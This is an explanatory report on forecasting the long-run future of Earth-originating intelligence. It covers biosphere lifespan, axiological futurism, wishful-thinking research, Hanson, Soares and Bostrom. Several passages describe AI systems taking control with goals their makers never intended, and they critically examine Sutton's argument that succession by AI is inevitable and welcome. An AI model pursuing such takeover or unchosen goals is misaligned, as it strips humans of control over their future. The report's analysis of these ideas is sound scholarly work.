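# The Likely Long-Run Future of Intelligence from Earth: How It Is Forecast, Apart from What Anyone Wants

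## What is being forecast, and over what span

Earth-originating intelligence means all minds descended from life on Earth or built by it. It includes humans, humans who have altered their own biology, brain emulations (software that reproduces how a particular brain works) and AI systems. Forecasts of its long-run future describe what will probably happen to these minds over thousands, millions or trillions of years: whether any survive, how many independent powers they form, what they value and how far from Earth they spread.

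The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to ruin for good its chances of developing in a desirable way. He uses "humanity" to mean all such life. His reason, in a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, is that people might evolve or redesign themselves until they could no longer interbreed with anyone alive today, and this need not be a catastrophe. Hilary Greaves similarly argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the replacement of humans by an AI or a competitor species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the newcomers were intelligent and sentient.

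Bostrom and Greaves both argue from what is worth caring about. A forecaster needs the wide term, "Earth-originating intelligence", to avoid leaving out much of what could happen. If humans die out in 2300 and the AI systems they built go on running factories and launching probes for another million years, a forecast about humans stops at 2300 and misses nearly everything that happens. A forecast about Earth-originating intelligence counts this case as survival and leaves open whether it is good. Such a forecast doesn't need Greaves's condition of sentience either. Whether the machines feel anything matters a great deal to the worth of that future, but they are part of what happens either way.

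### Centuries, a billion years, trillions of years

A forecaster can still reason about the next few centuries from existing states, technologies and habits of mind, and much of what comes later may be settled in that time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues (2023) argue that important features of the future are undetermined today but could become determined soon, by the standard of trillions of years. They have in mind the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

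The next natural limit is the end of complex life on Earth. The Sun brightens as it ages, and long before it swells into a red giant, about 5 billion years from now, the extra heat will disturb the cycle that regulates carbon dioxide. Rain carries the gas out of the air, it reacts with silicate rock, the products settle on the seafloor as carbonate, and volcanoes eventually return the carbon to the air. Warmth speeds up the reaction with rock, so a brighter Sun lowers carbon dioxide levels, which keeps the planet cooler but starves its plants. On this reasoning, Lovelock and Whitfield estimated in 1982 that plants had 100 million years left. Ten years later Caldeira and Kasting raised the figure to 900 million, because some plants, such as maize, can live on far less carbon dioxide than most.

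Recent estimates run longer. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, used data suggesting that carbon dioxide's reaction with rock depends only weakly on temperature. If so, carbon dioxide falls slowly, even rises for a while, and plants last 1.6 to 1.86 billion years until heat kills them. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, ran a three-dimensional climate model, which generally warms less under a brighter Sun than simpler models do. They treated strong and weak dependence on temperature as the two extremes. With strong dependence, plants starve after 1.35 billion years if they need 10 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and after 1.84 billion if some can manage on 1 part per million. With weak dependence, most land plants overheat after 1.68 billion years and all of them after 1.87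 billion. According to *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025), at least a billion years remains likely even if reactions on the seafloor remove extra carbon dioxide, but random swings in volcanic gas as large as those of the past billion years could well end plant life sooner.

Animals may have less time than plants. *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (Ozaki and Reinhard, 2021) estimates that oxygen will stay above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 ± 0.14 billion years. In its model, plants tend to run short of carbon dioxide. Graham and colleagues doubt that step, so we can't simply compare the oxygen estimate with the longer estimates for plants and take the lower. A billion years is still a reasonable rough estimate for complex life, and probably a low one for plants.

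These estimates assume that nobody intervenes. Graham and colleagues exclude technological intervention and extreme evolutionary adaptation from their result, and Haqq-Misra and Wolf discuss both as ways for life to survive longer. Machines also do not depend on photosynthesis. The billion years is therefore a limit on unassisted biological life on Earth, and it applies to Earth-originating intelligence only if that intelligence is still biological, still on Earth and unable to do anything about the climate.

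Beyond Earth, the supply of fuel for stars limits how long intelligence can last. *A Dying Universe*, by Adams and Laughlin, gives the lifetime of a star as roughly 10¹⁰ years × M^(−α), where M is the star's mass in units of the Sun's and α is between 3 and 4 for small stars. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass therefore burns for ten trillion years or more, at least a thousand times as long as the Sun. Adams and Laughlin expect the gas that forms new stars to run out after about 1 to 10 trillion years. The billion years left to complex life on Earth is one ten-thousandth of ten trillion years.

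*A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to the literature on the universe's far future, calls the length of the era of stars "still very, very uncertain". Adams and Laughlin also deliberately leave life out of their study, so their estimate of trillions of years covers how long energy will be available, not whether anyone will be there to use it. Finnveden and colleagues do consider life, and call it plausible that life in space could last for trillions of years. They say the limit could come from alien civilisations, the exhaustion of usable resources, or a physical event that disrupts the whole universe, though as far as they know standard cosmology does not predict such an event.

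Survival, values, extent in space and the number of independent powers can each be forecast over any of these spans, but some become harder to forecast faster than others as the span lengthens. Survival over centuries depends on wars, accidents and new technology. Over a billion years it depends on whether some minds have left Earth or learned to manage its climate. Over trillions of years it becomes almost the same question as extent in space, since nothing that stays on Earth is likely to outlast the Sun. Extent is the easiest of the four to say something about because it has physical limits.

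The number of independent powers is the number of agents that answer to no one above them. Bostrom calls a world with only one such power a singleton. Treaties and conquests could change the number within a lifetime, but over longer spans distance matters more. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if many groups set off to settle space in different directions, global coordination might become permanently impossible. Values are harder to forecast than any of these, because they can shift noticeably within two generations and no law of physics lets a forecaster predict where they will stop.

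### Degrees of belief, and forecasts with an "if"

A probability in this subject is a degree of belief rather than an observed frequency, because nobody can count how often planets like Earth reach a given outcome. Someone who gives an outcome 20% is as confident of it as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of five.

When Finnveden and colleagues call an institution "very stable", they appeal to what they call a pseudo-objective probability. This is the probability an observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations similar to ours, while still treating the weather and the DNA of future people as chance. To be 50% sure that an institution is very stable is to be 50% sure that this observer would expect it to last. The device is artificial, but it separates the forecaster's ignorance of how the world works from the chanciness of the world itself, which a single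 percentage would combine.

Much of the literature consists of conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a stated assumption holds. In an invented example, Ann thinks there is a 40% chance that people will build AI able to run a government without human staff. If they do, she thinks there is a 50% chance that a single political order will last a million years; if they don't, she thinks the chance is 2%. Her overall figure is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 21%. Ben accepts both of her conditional figures but puts the chance of such AI at 10%, so his overall figure is about 7%. Their overall figures differ by a factor of three only because they disagree about how likely such AI is, and the overall figures alone don't show this.

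Stating conditions also helps when people may read a forecast and act on it. "This will happen if no one acts to prevent it" can be a sound forecast even if the event never happens. But nobody can check a conditional forecast when its condition fails. A claim about what is possible is different from a conditional forecast. Finnveden and colleagues, for example, say that most of their claims concern what AGI would make feasible, and they only briefly discuss whether anyone would want to do those things.

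This report covers descriptive forecasts, which are claims about what will probably happen, worded so that people with opposed values could agree on whether they came true. "In the year 3000 most minds will be software" meets this standard if we specify how to count minds, while "In the year 3000 civilisation will be in decay" first needs a definition of decay. Even when a claim is well worded, a forecaster's wishes can affect the probability they give it.

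### How values will change, and how they should

John Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* (2021) tries to establish the systematic study of how values may change as a field. An axiology is a theory of what is good and bad. Danaher distinguishes descriptive or predictive inquiry into how human values will change, or are likely to, from normative inquiry into how they should change. The prediction that people in 2300 will not care about privacy is descriptive, whether or not the person making it welcomes that change.

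John Danaher complains that other futurists expect technology to change but assume that values will stay the same. In Vilaça and Karasinski (2023), *Interview with John Danaher on axiological futurism*, he gives the example of European Union debates on innovation, which treat dignity, freedom and equality as fixed and ask only whether a new technology respects them. Yet his parents grew up in an Ireland where the church imposed a social morality that he does not share. If values can change that much in fifty years, a forecast that assumes today's values will last a million years needs a special reason for doing so.

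Danaher maps what he calls axiological possibility space, the range of value systems that a civilisation could hold, and then asks how a civilisation might move within it. Equality, for instance, can mean equality of opportunity or of outcome. A society may rate each high or low, which gives four positions. The space grows very quickly. Danaher cites work by Oliver Scott Curry and Mark Alfano that derives moral systems from seven kinds of cooperative game, each with a limited number of stable strategies. This approach yields just over 2,000 possible systems, and far more once the games combine.

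Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, would consider only value systems that are "realistic possibilities". These need some positive support, such as a known mechanism that could produce them or a historical precedent, beyond not being ruled out by present knowledge. That is a sensible filter for the coming century. For software minds a million years from now, precedent will mostly be missing, so forecasts will have to rely mainly on arguments about mechanism.

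What people judge desirable helps to decide what happens. *Future of Values. Some reflections* (2021), a post on a University of Turku blog, objects that the two inquiries are therefore intertwined. This weakens the case for a separate descriptive inquiry less than it seems to, because forecasters who have to predict people's opinions about what is good can predict that people will act on an opinion without sharing it.

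Lundgren (2023), in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, accepts the project but proposes revising its definition so that it focuses on disagreements and compares different axiologies. The focus on disagreements is more useful to a forecaster. Asking what future minds will value encourages a single answer for everyone, but it may be easier to predict whether they will still disagree, and about what.

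Danaher describes the aim as scenario planning and offers no probabilities. Hopster likewise wants to anticipate what might occur without predicting what will. Buhler (2023), in *Predicting what future people value*, goes further and argues against the assumption that our descendants' values must be either much like ours or impossible to predict. But when a reader asked what the field had achieved, he claimed no successful predictions, only important considerations, such as the argument that competition to colonise space might weed out compassion. So far, axiological futurism seems able to list possible outcomes, but their odds have to come from arguments about what pushes a civilisation towards one or another.

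### Six views

Six such arguments dominate the literature:

- Competition shapes future minds: the minds that survive and multiply best come to predominate, whatever anyone would have chosen.
- One order becomes permanent: some set of rulers, institutions or values gains control and then lasts for an extremely long time.
- AI successors have values nobody chose: AI systems take over the running of the world with goals that their makers did not intend.
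- Values converge: as different minds learn more and reflect for longer, they come to want similar things.
- Intelligence ends early: every mind of earthly origin dies out long before physics would require it.
- The long run cannot be forecast: the choices of future minds are too uncertain for anyone to attach useful probabilities to the other outcomes.

Finnveden and colleagues begin with a similar list, leaving out only the view about AI successors. They discuss that outcome later, as the likely result if people keep building more capable AI without learning to control its goals. They argue that a permanent order is feasible and think radical unpredictability is unlikely, but they accept that one could reasonably argue for early extinction, competition or convergence as the probable outcome.

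More than one of the views could be right, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. For example, AI systems with values nobody chose might establish a permanent order, or competition might last ten thousand years before a single power won.

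## Keeping predictions apart from wishes

Most people who argue for one of these six views also care how the future turns out, and this can affect their forecasts. They may expect what they hope for. They may also overstate what they fear. For example, someone who privately thinks a disaster has a 10% chance may announce 50%, because the higher figure is more likely to make governments act. Readers can't tell the announced figure from an honest one.

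The wording of a forecast can also contain a preference. Nobody can check "Humanity will fulfil its potential" without first deciding which of the many things humanity could become count as its potential. "Progress" usually means change that the speaker approves of. "Catastrophe" causes more trouble, because forecasters often attach probabilities to it. Suppose Carla and Dev both think it 80% likely that AI systems will have replaced all humans by the year 3000. Carla would call this a catastrophe and Dev would not, so she puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% or more, while he might put it at 5%, even though they expect the same events.

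Some people infer "it should happen" from "it will happen", or the reverse. One person argues that machines will inevitably replace us, so we ought to welcome them. Another argues that a world without humans would be so terrible that people will surely prevent it. The second argument depends on the factual claim that people usually prevent terrible things in time, which is open to doubt.

### Experiments on wishful thinking

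Desirability bias is the tendency to think an outcome more likely because one wants it. In the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, cite this survey and many like it, but point out that such surveys do not show that wishes caused the predictions. What people know about a candidate may lead them both to like him and to expect him to win, and some voters come to support whoever they think is winning. To show causation, a researcher has to give people a reason to want an outcome and see whether their forecasts change.

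Krizan and Windschitl found only 17 reports of research that varied whether people wanted an outcome and measured whether they expected it, mostly with games of chance. Marks introduced the best-known design in 1951. She told children what proportion of a pack were picture cards and asked whether they expected to draw one. Drawing a picture card won a point with some packs and lost a point with others. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw it if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Irwin repeated the experiment with university students in 1953 and found a much smaller gap. Across all the packs, 61% expected the card when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

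Krizan and Windschitl then averaged the results of the studies that reported enough detail:

| Task | What people had to give | Samples (people) | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A prediction of which outcome would occur | 12 (841) | Odds ratio 2.26 |
| Games of chance | A probability or a level of confidence | 9 (286) | g = 0.01 |
| More realistic events, such as contests | A probability | 5 (409) | g = 0.20 |

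The odds ratio is the odds that people predict an outcome when they want it, divided by the odds when they don't. A ratio of 2.26 is roughly what we would get if 60% of people predicted the card when they wanted it and 40% when they didn't. The measure g is the difference between the average answers in the two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of the answers. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small.

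In games of chance, wanting a card made people more likely to predict it but had almost no effect on the probability they gave it. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people who know half the cards are marked can simply answer "50%" when asked for a probability. If they have to say yes or no, they have no reason to think either answer more likely, so they may choose the one they want. The effect on predictions tended to be largest for packs with half the cards marked, though the differences between packs were not statistically significant. Some apparent wishful thinking may therefore be a way of breaking ties.

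The few studies of more realistic events disagree. Price put people into two darts teams and asked how likely a player from each was to throw closer to the bull's-eye. People rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. Klein offered people $15 if a particular contestant won a dot-estimation game. The prize made them more optimistic only when they had first learned who won the opening round, so they seem to have needed some evidence to support their hopes. In their own experiment, Krizan and Windschitl paid people more if a teammate won at trivia. Participants were too optimistic about easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. The average of 0.20 also leaves out two experiments that found no significant effect, because their published report lacked the necessary figures.

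In a later field study, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected predictions from American football fans over a season and found a more persistent bias. The fans had incentives to be accurate and plenty of feedback, but they were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. The researchers compared predictions across different preferences and match-ups, and concluded that the optimism came from what fans wanted to happen. Experience can help people tell strong teams from weak ones without removing this bias, because it also gives them more material to justify the prediction they prefer.

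None of these experiments asked about anything centuries away, so the size of the bias in long-run forecasts is unknown. There are reasons to expect it to be larger than in the card games. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people hold their wishes in check when they know that the outcome may prove them wrong, and no forecaster will live to see the outcome of a prediction about the year one million. The forecaster also can't calculate the odds as one can with a pack of cards, and has a lot of ambiguous evidence to choose from. But we can't correct for the bias by lowering every hopeful forecast by a fixed amount, because wanting something can also make people pessimistic, for instance when they fear disappointment.

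### Hanson's ratings and Soares's grades

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". In an interview with Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he says he fixes a set of assumptions and then uses standard social science to work out what would follow. For example, he assumes there is little regulation, which Fitch notes is different from advocating it.

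In a June 2016 post on the economics website Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asked Hanson to rate three things on a scale from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise: Earth as it is, the age of em as Hanson describes it, and the age of em if it ended in human extinction within a year. Hanson first objected that he wrote as an expert on facts, not values, so his personal values should not matter to the quality of the book. He then answered 2, 5 and 4.9.

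In a second Econlib post (2016), Caplan was appalled that Hanson seemed to treat the extinction of humanity as a minor harm. He said it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that no number of ems could make up for it. Hanson replied that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is an enormous harm if the total value of the future is enormous. He had also taken Caplan's first question to be about the value of the entire future, so he rated a history in which humans never build ems or any other AI and eventually die out naturally. The two men therefore meant different things by the points on the scale, which explains part of their quarrel.

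Hanson is right that his ratings do not affect whether his predictions follow from his assumptions. If competition would push wages in an em economy down to subsistence, it would do so whether or not he likes the result. But Caplan's complaint in these posts is that Hanson's values explain why he shows so little interest in humans in the book. That criticism could be fair even if everything the book predicts about ems is correct, because readers may most need to know what happens to humans.

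Caplan also wrote that he was "not even slightly worried" about robots wiping out mankind. Suspicions about a forecaster's motives aren't evidence about robots or ems, whether the suspicion is that Caplan dismisses the idea because he can't bear it or that Hanson believes in the age of em because he likes it.

Hanson kept his ratings out of his forecast. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, instead asked for probabilities of outcomes that he had already graded by how good they were. He used a scale of seven grades, devised largely by his colleague Rob Bensinger. In the top grade, "Strong Utopia", the future realises at least 95% of its potential value. The bottom grade, "Strong Dystopia", is about as bad as physically possible. Soares gave odds for each grade in four scenarios:

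- humans build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and succeed in aiming it at what people would ideally want;
- humans never build superintelligence;
- aliens with superintelligence take over;
- humans build a superintelligence that does not aim at what people would ideally want.

He invited readers to write down their own odds before looking at his. One reader began to fill in the table but stopped because he did not know whether "value" meant value by his own lights or by the values humanity would hold after much more learning and reflection. Someone answered that he should use his own idea of what is good. This lets each reader fill in the table, but their answers are no longer about the same thing, so Carla and Dev could give very different odds of "Strong Utopia" while expecting the same events.

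Another reader objected that the definitions of two scenarios already implied the answer. Asking how well things go if people solve every problem in aiming superintelligence at what they'd ideally want is close to asking how likely a good outcome is, given a machine that produces good outcomes. The reply largely accepted this for that scenario. Most people would probably agree about the result, and any disagreement would mostly be about words, but the question was still useful as a baseline. According to the reply, there would be real disagreement about the AI with the wrong aims, since it might do something close to what people want or something wildly different.

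One part of Soares's answer does keep prediction and value apart. He estimated that if humans never built superintelligence, there would be a 50% chance that evolved aliens would take over our part of the universe, a 30% chance that AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control. He called these wild guesses, but people with opposed values could at least agree on which of the three had happened. Each person could then rate the three outcomes. Suppose Carla rates control by aliens at 3 out of 10, by alien AI at 1 and by humans at 7. Her average is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 7, or 3.2. If Dev rates them at 7, 5 and 7, his average is 6.4, twice Carla's. Because they share a forecast, the difference comes entirely from their ratings.

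### Sutton's case for succession by AI

Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, he argued that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", in four steps:

1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
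2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

All four steps are descriptive, so someone who dreads the conclusion could accept every one of them. Patel, who has worries about it, said that he did. The weak point is Sutton's confidence that the steps are "clear and sure to happen". If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 66%, which is far from certain. AI might still take over by some other route if one of them failed.

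Step one is true today, but the argument needs it to stay true until AI systems have gained power. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton urges people to "resist the calls for centralised control", because central authorities might abuse their power or slow everything down. He may be right about those dangers, but if his campaigning makes a difference, step one depends on what people decide and could fail if enough of them decide otherwise.

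Sutton has given odds for something close to steps two and three. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he had put the chance of something like AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reports him saying in July 2026 that it might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. Because these forecasts have dates, the passage of time can give evidence for or against them, whereas someone who says only that AGI is inevitable could still say so in 2100 if it had not arrived.

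Step four needs an argument Sutton does not give in the interview. Clever people often work for less clever people who own the company, so we need a reason to think AI systems would not keep working for their owners. Gaining power also does not require killing everyone else. In a discussion with Sutton, Agüera y Arcas said there are virtually no cases on record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton agreed and said he wants to develop approaches that avoid dominance.

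The conclusion is also very broad. It covers both a world in which machines have displaced all humans and one in which humans with AI implants run things much as before. This breadth makes the forecast more likely to come true but less informative.

After the four steps, Sutton says that some possible outcomes are good and some bad, and he asks "how we should feel about it". The rest is mostly endorsement. He encourages people to think positively and says we should be proud. He argues that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that AI would be a great success in that effort. He also describes a shift from minds that copy themselves without understanding how they work to minds that design other minds. This is a factual claim, which people can accept without feeling proud.

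Sutton says it is "our choice" whether to see AI systems as our offspring or be horrified by them. Patel answers that kinship doesn't settle the matter, since Nazis were human too and we would still worry if we learned that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton then openly makes a value judgement, that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", and says he is therefore open to change. Patel replies that someone unhappy with the tsar would still want to know what kind of revolution was being proposed.

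Sutton adds that most people have little influence over the future and should not feel entitled to have it go their way. Having little influence would be a reason not to waste effort, but it wouldn't make every outcome acceptable. He also wants change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with a change that will come whatever people want.

In the interview, Sutton's predictions and endorsements are easy to tell apart because one follows the other, but they are harder to separate elsewhere. According to a summary by the blogger galtay, Sutton opens a 2025 conference talk by stating that superintelligent agents are coming and will be good for the world. BetaKit reports him saying that creating intelligent machines is part of humans' role in the universe. The word "role" presumably implies that humans are supposed to create them, which adds a duty to the prediction.

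Sutton also has a professional stake in the outcome, because he is now building AI at his own laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He may expect AI to take over because he wants it to, or he may have come to welcome something he already expected, as Roosevelt's voters may have. Either way, we can't tell from his motives whether the four steps are true.

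### Remedies and their limits

A forecaster can begin by describing outcomes without grading them. Instead of predicting "succession", she might ask whether AI systems will own or direct more than half of the world's economic output in 2200 without needing any human's approval. The question is clumsier, but Sutton and his critics could agree on how to answer it. Some of what people care about is hard to put this way. Soares grades futures partly on whether they contain a lot of conscious experience or little to none, which for many people matters more than who owns what. But there is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so a forecaster who insists on checkable outcomes may have to leave it out.

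Another remedy is to start from a no-action baseline. In a passage quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson recommends working out "what is likely to happen if we do nothing" before considering what we might do to change it. The Institute's reviewer then asks whether the age of em is a future we want, which is the right order for the two questions.

People keep passing laws, signing treaties and going on strike, so a forecaster has to decide how much of this to include in the baseline. Hanson assumes little regulation, partly because it makes the analysis simpler. He told Fitch that theorists look for their keys under the lamppost, where they can see. But governments today regulate a great deal, so assuming little regulation means assuming a change from the present. A baseline is clearer if the forecaster states who refrains from doing what,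 for example "if no government restricts the copying of ems".

Asking for probabilities and values in separate questions would have helped Soares's confused reader. The card experiments also suggest that asking for a percentage is better than asking for a yes or no. Separate questions make a disagreement easier to locate, but they don't stop forecasters from rating an outcome as more likely because they hope for it, as the people in Price's darts teams did.

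Forecasters with opposed values can check one another. If Carla and Dev agree on 80% although one dreads the outcome and the other doesn't mind it, wishful thinking is less likely to explain the figure. Where they disagree, averaging can cancel some of the bias. For example, 27% of Hoover's supporters in 1932 did not predict that he would win. If they all expected Roosevelt to win, 60% of a panel with equal numbers of Roosevelt and Hoover supporters would have correctly predicted a Roosevelt victory. Averaging helps in this way only if the panel includes both camps and they are about equally biased. People often choose to study the long-run future because they share a worry or a hope, so a panel of them may all lean the same way.

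Wishes can affect how people bet, even though betting is supposed to reveal what they believe. In one experiment that Krizan and Windschitl review, 62% of participants bet more on cards they wanted to see than on cards they didn't, and 22.5% did the reverse. This is not clear evidence about their beliefs, because someone who will lose money if a marked card turns up may refuse to bet on it simply because that feels like betting against herself. Paying people for accuracy, or asking them for it, also did little to reduce wishful predictions in games of chance. The odds ratio was 2.09 in the studies that did so and 2.31 in those that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

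Long-run forecasts add a more basic problem, since a bet on the year 10,000 will never pay the person who made it, and a bet on human extinction can't pay anyone. People can still bet on earlier steps, such as whether AGI will exist by 2040, but betting can't test forecasts of the later steps, which often matter more.

### Forecasts that change what people do

People's reactions to a forecast can make it wrong, even if the forecaster has no wishes about the outcome. Suppose a war is 60% likely if nobody forecasts it, and every ten points in a published forecast prompts enough diplomacy to lower the chance by five points. If a forecaster publishes 60%, the chance falls to 30% and her forecast is wrong. Her forecast is accurate if she publishes 40%, because the chance then falls by 20 points to 40%. She could also publish "60% if nobody reacts to this", which remains correct but tells readers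 less about whether there will be a war.

Publishing a forecast can sometimes change the outcome, so that more than one forecast would be accurate. Suppose people who oppose handing government over to AI will give up if a respected forecaster puts the chance of a handover above 50%, and the chance will then be 80%. If she puts it below 50%, they will organise, and the chance will be 20%. Either 80% or 20% would be accurate if she published it, so she can't use evidence to choose between them. If she publishes one, she has to choose it on other grounds, probably her view of which future is better. Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable might work a little like this, if people who believe it stop trying to prevent it.

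Forecasts probably affect some outcomes less than others. No forecast changes how long the Sun will burn. A forecast of what minds will value in a million years may have little effect on those minds, but it can affect what people do in this century, and according to some of the six views, this century could determine much of what follows.

Forecasters' values also affect which questions get answered. Hanson told Fitch that he works on what he finds interesting and important, and as a result we have a detailed account of an em economy and much less about what happens to humans in it. Soares asked about utopias and dystopias because he cares how good the future is. These choices make some futures more vivid than others without making any particular probability wrong, but a reader can easily mistake a detailed future for a likely one. Hanson himself puts the odds that his book's forecast is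 completely accurate at less than one in a thousand.

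## The view that competition will shape future minds

Selection requires that minds, or groups of minds, differ from one another, that their successors resemble them, and that some kinds grow faster because of their differences. The faster-growing kinds then make up a growing share of the total, whether or not anyone wants them to. Successors could inherit a gene, a piece of code, a company's hiring policy or a religious rule about birth control.

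A small difference in growth rate is enough for one kind of mind to displace another, if the difference lasts. Suppose two lineages of software minds own all the world's resources between them. One owns 99% and grows at 2.0% a year, and the other owns 1% and grows at 2.1%. With continuous compounding, the smaller lineage gains on the larger by a factor of e^(0.001t) in t years. Its share rises only from 1% to 1.1% in the first century, but the two are equal when e^(0.001t) = 99, which takes about 4,600 years. After another 4,600 years, the lineage that started with 1% has 99%.

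But total resources can't grow at 2% a year for 4,600 years, because they would have to increase by a factor of about 10⁴⁰. If we measure resources by energy, humans now use roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts, and at 2% annual growth they would need more than the Sun's entire output in about 1,500 years. The faster lineage would own only about 4.5% by then. Expanding into space would not sustain this growth either. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that even if we colonised space in every direction at the speed of light, our resources would grow only polynomially, while a population can grow exponentially.

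Selection can continue after growth stops. On an island that can feed only a thousand rabbits, a variety that leaves slightly more offspring will still take over, because every extra rabbit of one kind means one fewer of another. The same would happen to the two lineages if the faster one could keep displacing the slower. But if owners can hold on to what they have, the shares stay at 4.5% and 95.5%, where they were when growth ended. A forecast therefore depends not only on growth rates but also, to a large extent, on whether there is a defensive advantage, meaning that holding territory or resources takes much less effort than seizing them.

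### Farming, and other changes nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The direction need not be bad. Assadi excludes compromises that fully satisfy no one, and competition that someone sets up for a purpose, such as elections.

Assadi's main historical case is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so they could support larger populations, and they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, and Assadi answers that it wasn't really a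 mistake, since no one chose it.

This is good evidence that a practice can spread across the world while making the people who follow it less healthy, although Assadi claims only that it is a plausible reading of the archaeology. It is weaker evidence about values, because we can learn something from skeletons about how early farmers ate but very little about what they cared about. So we can't tell whether farming changed what people wanted or only what they could get.

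Assadi describes two ways in which competition could determine the long-run future. If technology eventually stops improving, the practices that compete best at that level of technology may stay dominant indefinitely. Farming societies did not stay dominant, because industry later transformed them. Competition could also change what the competitors want. Their descendants might later stop competing and choose a future together, but competition would already have changed the values guiding their choice.

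All this is hard to believe today, because countries do many things that seem bad for them and suffer little for it. Assadi's example, which he admits is controversial, is that many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear is generally safer and more of it would help their economies. He gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, incomes are now far above subsistence, but there may be a limit to the wealth anyone can extract from fixed resources, and population growth could then bring incomes back down. Second, technology now changes so quickly that no set of institutions has time to win before conditions change again, but selection will have longer to act if progress slows.

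New technology might equally let people escape competition. AGI systems could preserve values with digital error correction, they need not age, and their owners could reset them if their goals drifted. People who no longer died of old age would not have to hand power to successors who disagreed with them. Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between many powers or a strong defensive advantage could each stop competition from deciding the outcome, and he regards the question as open.

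### Minds selected for work

In "The Mindless Outsourcers", one of two scenarios about digital minds in Bostrom's 2004 paper, people become uploads (brain emulations) and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to separate out parts of a mind, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work better together and earn more. An upload that buys its arithmetic from a specialist firm has lower costs than one that does its own, and the same may apply to language and eventually to decisions about its personal life. Uploads that keep all their faculties, which Bostrom compares to people who knit their own cardigans, lose out over time. The economy could end up full of very intelligent arrangements of these parts, with nobody conscious among them.

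This depends on whether modules from different minds work well together. Bostrom accepts that a mathematics module might have to fit the language module so closely that the most efficient package would be about as complex as a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to be confident that it would, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, future minds are conscious but no longer do most of what people do for its own sake, such as joking, dancing, sport and friendship. Enjoying these things helped our ancestors reproduce, but the activity that helps future minds multiply might be non-stop repetitive work aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

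To show that such outcomes aren't absurd, Bostrom argues that humans are out of balance with their present environment. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Humans also reproduce slowly, so for two centuries economies have been able to grow faster than populations, and average income has risen. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would be adults. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every three days, there would be over a billion of them in three months. A welfare programme that guaranteed each of them an income would go bankrupt however fast the economy grew, and average income would fall until they could no longer afford to make more copies.

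One possible objection is that animals and people have always benefited from doing things that look useless. A peacock's tail, for example, shows that the peacock is fit because it is a burden. Future minds might likewise write poetry to show off. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but gives reasons to doubt it. Much display in nature is about attracting mates, which uploads don't need. Uploads may also have more efficient ways to prove their abilities, much as a bank today checks an applicant's financial records rather than their watch. Even if uploads do show off, they may do it by destroying wealth instead of writing poetry.

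Bostrom points out that minds can lose a competition in two senses. They can run out of resources and die, or they can survive, perhaps without falling in number, as a shrinking fraction of the total. Forecasters should say which they mean, because a forecast that minds with hobbies will control less than 1% of resources in a million years is compatible with there being far more such minds than there are people now. Bostrom does not claim that either scenario will happen, and he says we have no strong reason to think that conditions will or won't favour them. He wants to undermine confidence that evolution will keep producing things we value.

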